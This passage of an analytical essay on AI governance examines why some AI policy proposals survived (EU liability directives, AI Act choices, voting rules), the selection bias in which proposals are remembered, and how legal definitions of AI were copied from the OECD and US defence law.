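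Testing AI systems and approving them require the same experts and much the same tests, but only a regulator with a veto has to decide which results are good enough. China has set pass marks for political content, which suggests that approval becomes easier once a government has defined an acceptable answer.

Tutt had a clear standard for hiring programs, the four-fifths guideline, but Congress has not required approval for them either. The lack of a good test therefore cannot be the only reason the United States has no approval system. The cost to companies and the long American preference for leaving computing to the market must also have contributed.

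The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive and a new Product Liability Directive on the same day, to the same Parliament and governments. Only the Product Liability Directive survived, even though it makes companies pay for harm when they haven't been careless, so companies' preferences alone don't explain the outcome. It probably survived because it updated a 1985 directive that every member state had already written into national law, whereas the AI Liability Directive would have changed 27 different national systems of negligence law.

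Timing is another possible explanation. Negotiators reached a deal on product liability in December 2023. The other proposal was still pending when Europeans elected a new Parliament in June 2024 and the next Commission began to cut back regulation. With a faster start, it might have passed too. But an update to a familiar law is quicker to negotiate, so having an older law to build on may have helped the product liability proposal by saving time.

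The AI Act allows an even closer comparison because the same lawmakers dealt with facial recognition and military AI at once. They restricted live facial recognition by police and left out military AI altogether. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, so the lawmakers had little legal power to regulate military AI. The difference is therefore only weak evidence for the rivalry explanation, though it is consistent with it.

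Voting rules also affected which proposals survived. A city ban needs only a majority of one council, but the convention requires consensus, which may explain why no weapons treaty exists. A treaty written outside the convention would probably leave out the countries that matter most, possibly because of rivalry.

### Too few cases, and a biased selection

Even careful comparison of sixteen proposals cannot reveal much about why some survived. If each of the five explanations is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations. At least half of these never occurred, so nobody can observe, for example, what would have happened to an easily measured rule that companies opposed and no institution could host.

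The cases are also linked. New York's governor negotiated her state's law into a form close to California's, so the two laws are hardly separate evidence that disclosure is politically easier than a ban. OpenAI, Anthropic and FLI took part in several of the debates, sometimes through the same people, so if one company changes its position, it can affect half a dozen outcomes.

A more serious difficulty is that people have forgotten some proposals. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review that aimed for broad coverage, estimates that it captured at best about 70% of the work on many of its questions, partly because much of that work is unpublished. Ideas that officials rejected in private meetings are even less likely to have left a record.

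An invented example shows how misleading selective memory can be. Suppose people made 100 proposals, 40 with a large company's support and 60 without, and one in ten of each group became law, so company support made no difference. Everyone remembers the ten laws, four of which had company support. People also remember half of the 36 failures with company support, but only one in nine of the 54 without it. The remembered record then contains 22 proposals with company support, of which 18% succeeded, and 12 without it, of which 50% succeeded. A historian using that record might conclude that company support hurt a proposal's chances.

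The bias could run in either direction, and its size is unknown. A better study would start with a list of proposals compiled before their outcomes were known, such as every submission to a public consultation, and track what happened to each one.

No evidence connects the commission Calo proposed with the institutes that Britain and the United States founded in 2023. If officials reached the idea independently, his proposal did not survive in any useful sense. People facing similar problems would then have designed similar bodies, and a shortage of technical staff in government might be enough to explain the resemblance.

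### Definitions that lawmakers copied

Legal definitions of AI are a case where descent is visible in the text. Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook from the policy group Aspen Digital, sort them into four families. Almost every law or bill that defines AI uses a version of one of these:

| Family | Source | What it emphasises |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | US defence act, 2018 | Human-like or rational behaviour, and techniques such as machine learning |
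| AI system | OECD recommendation, 2019 | Machines that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions |
| Automated decision system | Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill of 2019 | The effect of a decision on people |
| General-purpose AI | EU AI Act | Models with many possible uses |

Congress first defined AI in the defence act. Two of the definition's five parts cover systems "designed to think or act like a human" and systems "designed to act rationally". These are the textbook categories that Scherer had found unsatisfactory for regulation. They suited the Defense Department, which wanted a broad term for budgets and planning. Later drafters borrowed the definition for other purposes, but Adams and colleagues think it is too vague for rules that need precise limits.

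The clearest example of copying is the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates American AI research. Its definition of AI shares 21 consecutive words with the OECD's 2019 definition, including "machine-based system that can, for a given set of human-defined objectives", and differs in that passage only by a comma. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, especially since the United States had endorsed the OECD's text. The Biden and Trump administrations both later used the Act's definition in executive orders.

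A law that copies a definition can also keep wording that the source later drops. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, partly to cover programs that generate text and images. The American act still has the older wording, which mentions predictions, recommendations and decisions but not generated content, so a lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover a program that writes poems.

Claims that one text drew on another still need to be checked against the wording of both. The handbook's chapter on the OECD lists Canada's directive on automated decisions among the texts that used the 2019 definition. But the Canadian definition quoted in the same chapter shares almost no wording with the OECD's. It covers technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision makers". The chapter also traces the EU's AI Act to the 2019 definition, although the Act is closer to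 the revised one.

Lawmakers probably borrow definitions more readily than powers because definitions save drafting work and impose nothing by themselves. A borrowed definition is therefore poor evidence that lawmakers shared the original author's aims. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have made large companies assess their automated systems, never passed, but its approach to defining those systems later appeared in the proposed ten-year block on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025. If enacted, the block could have stopped states from imposing the kind of duty the definition was written for.
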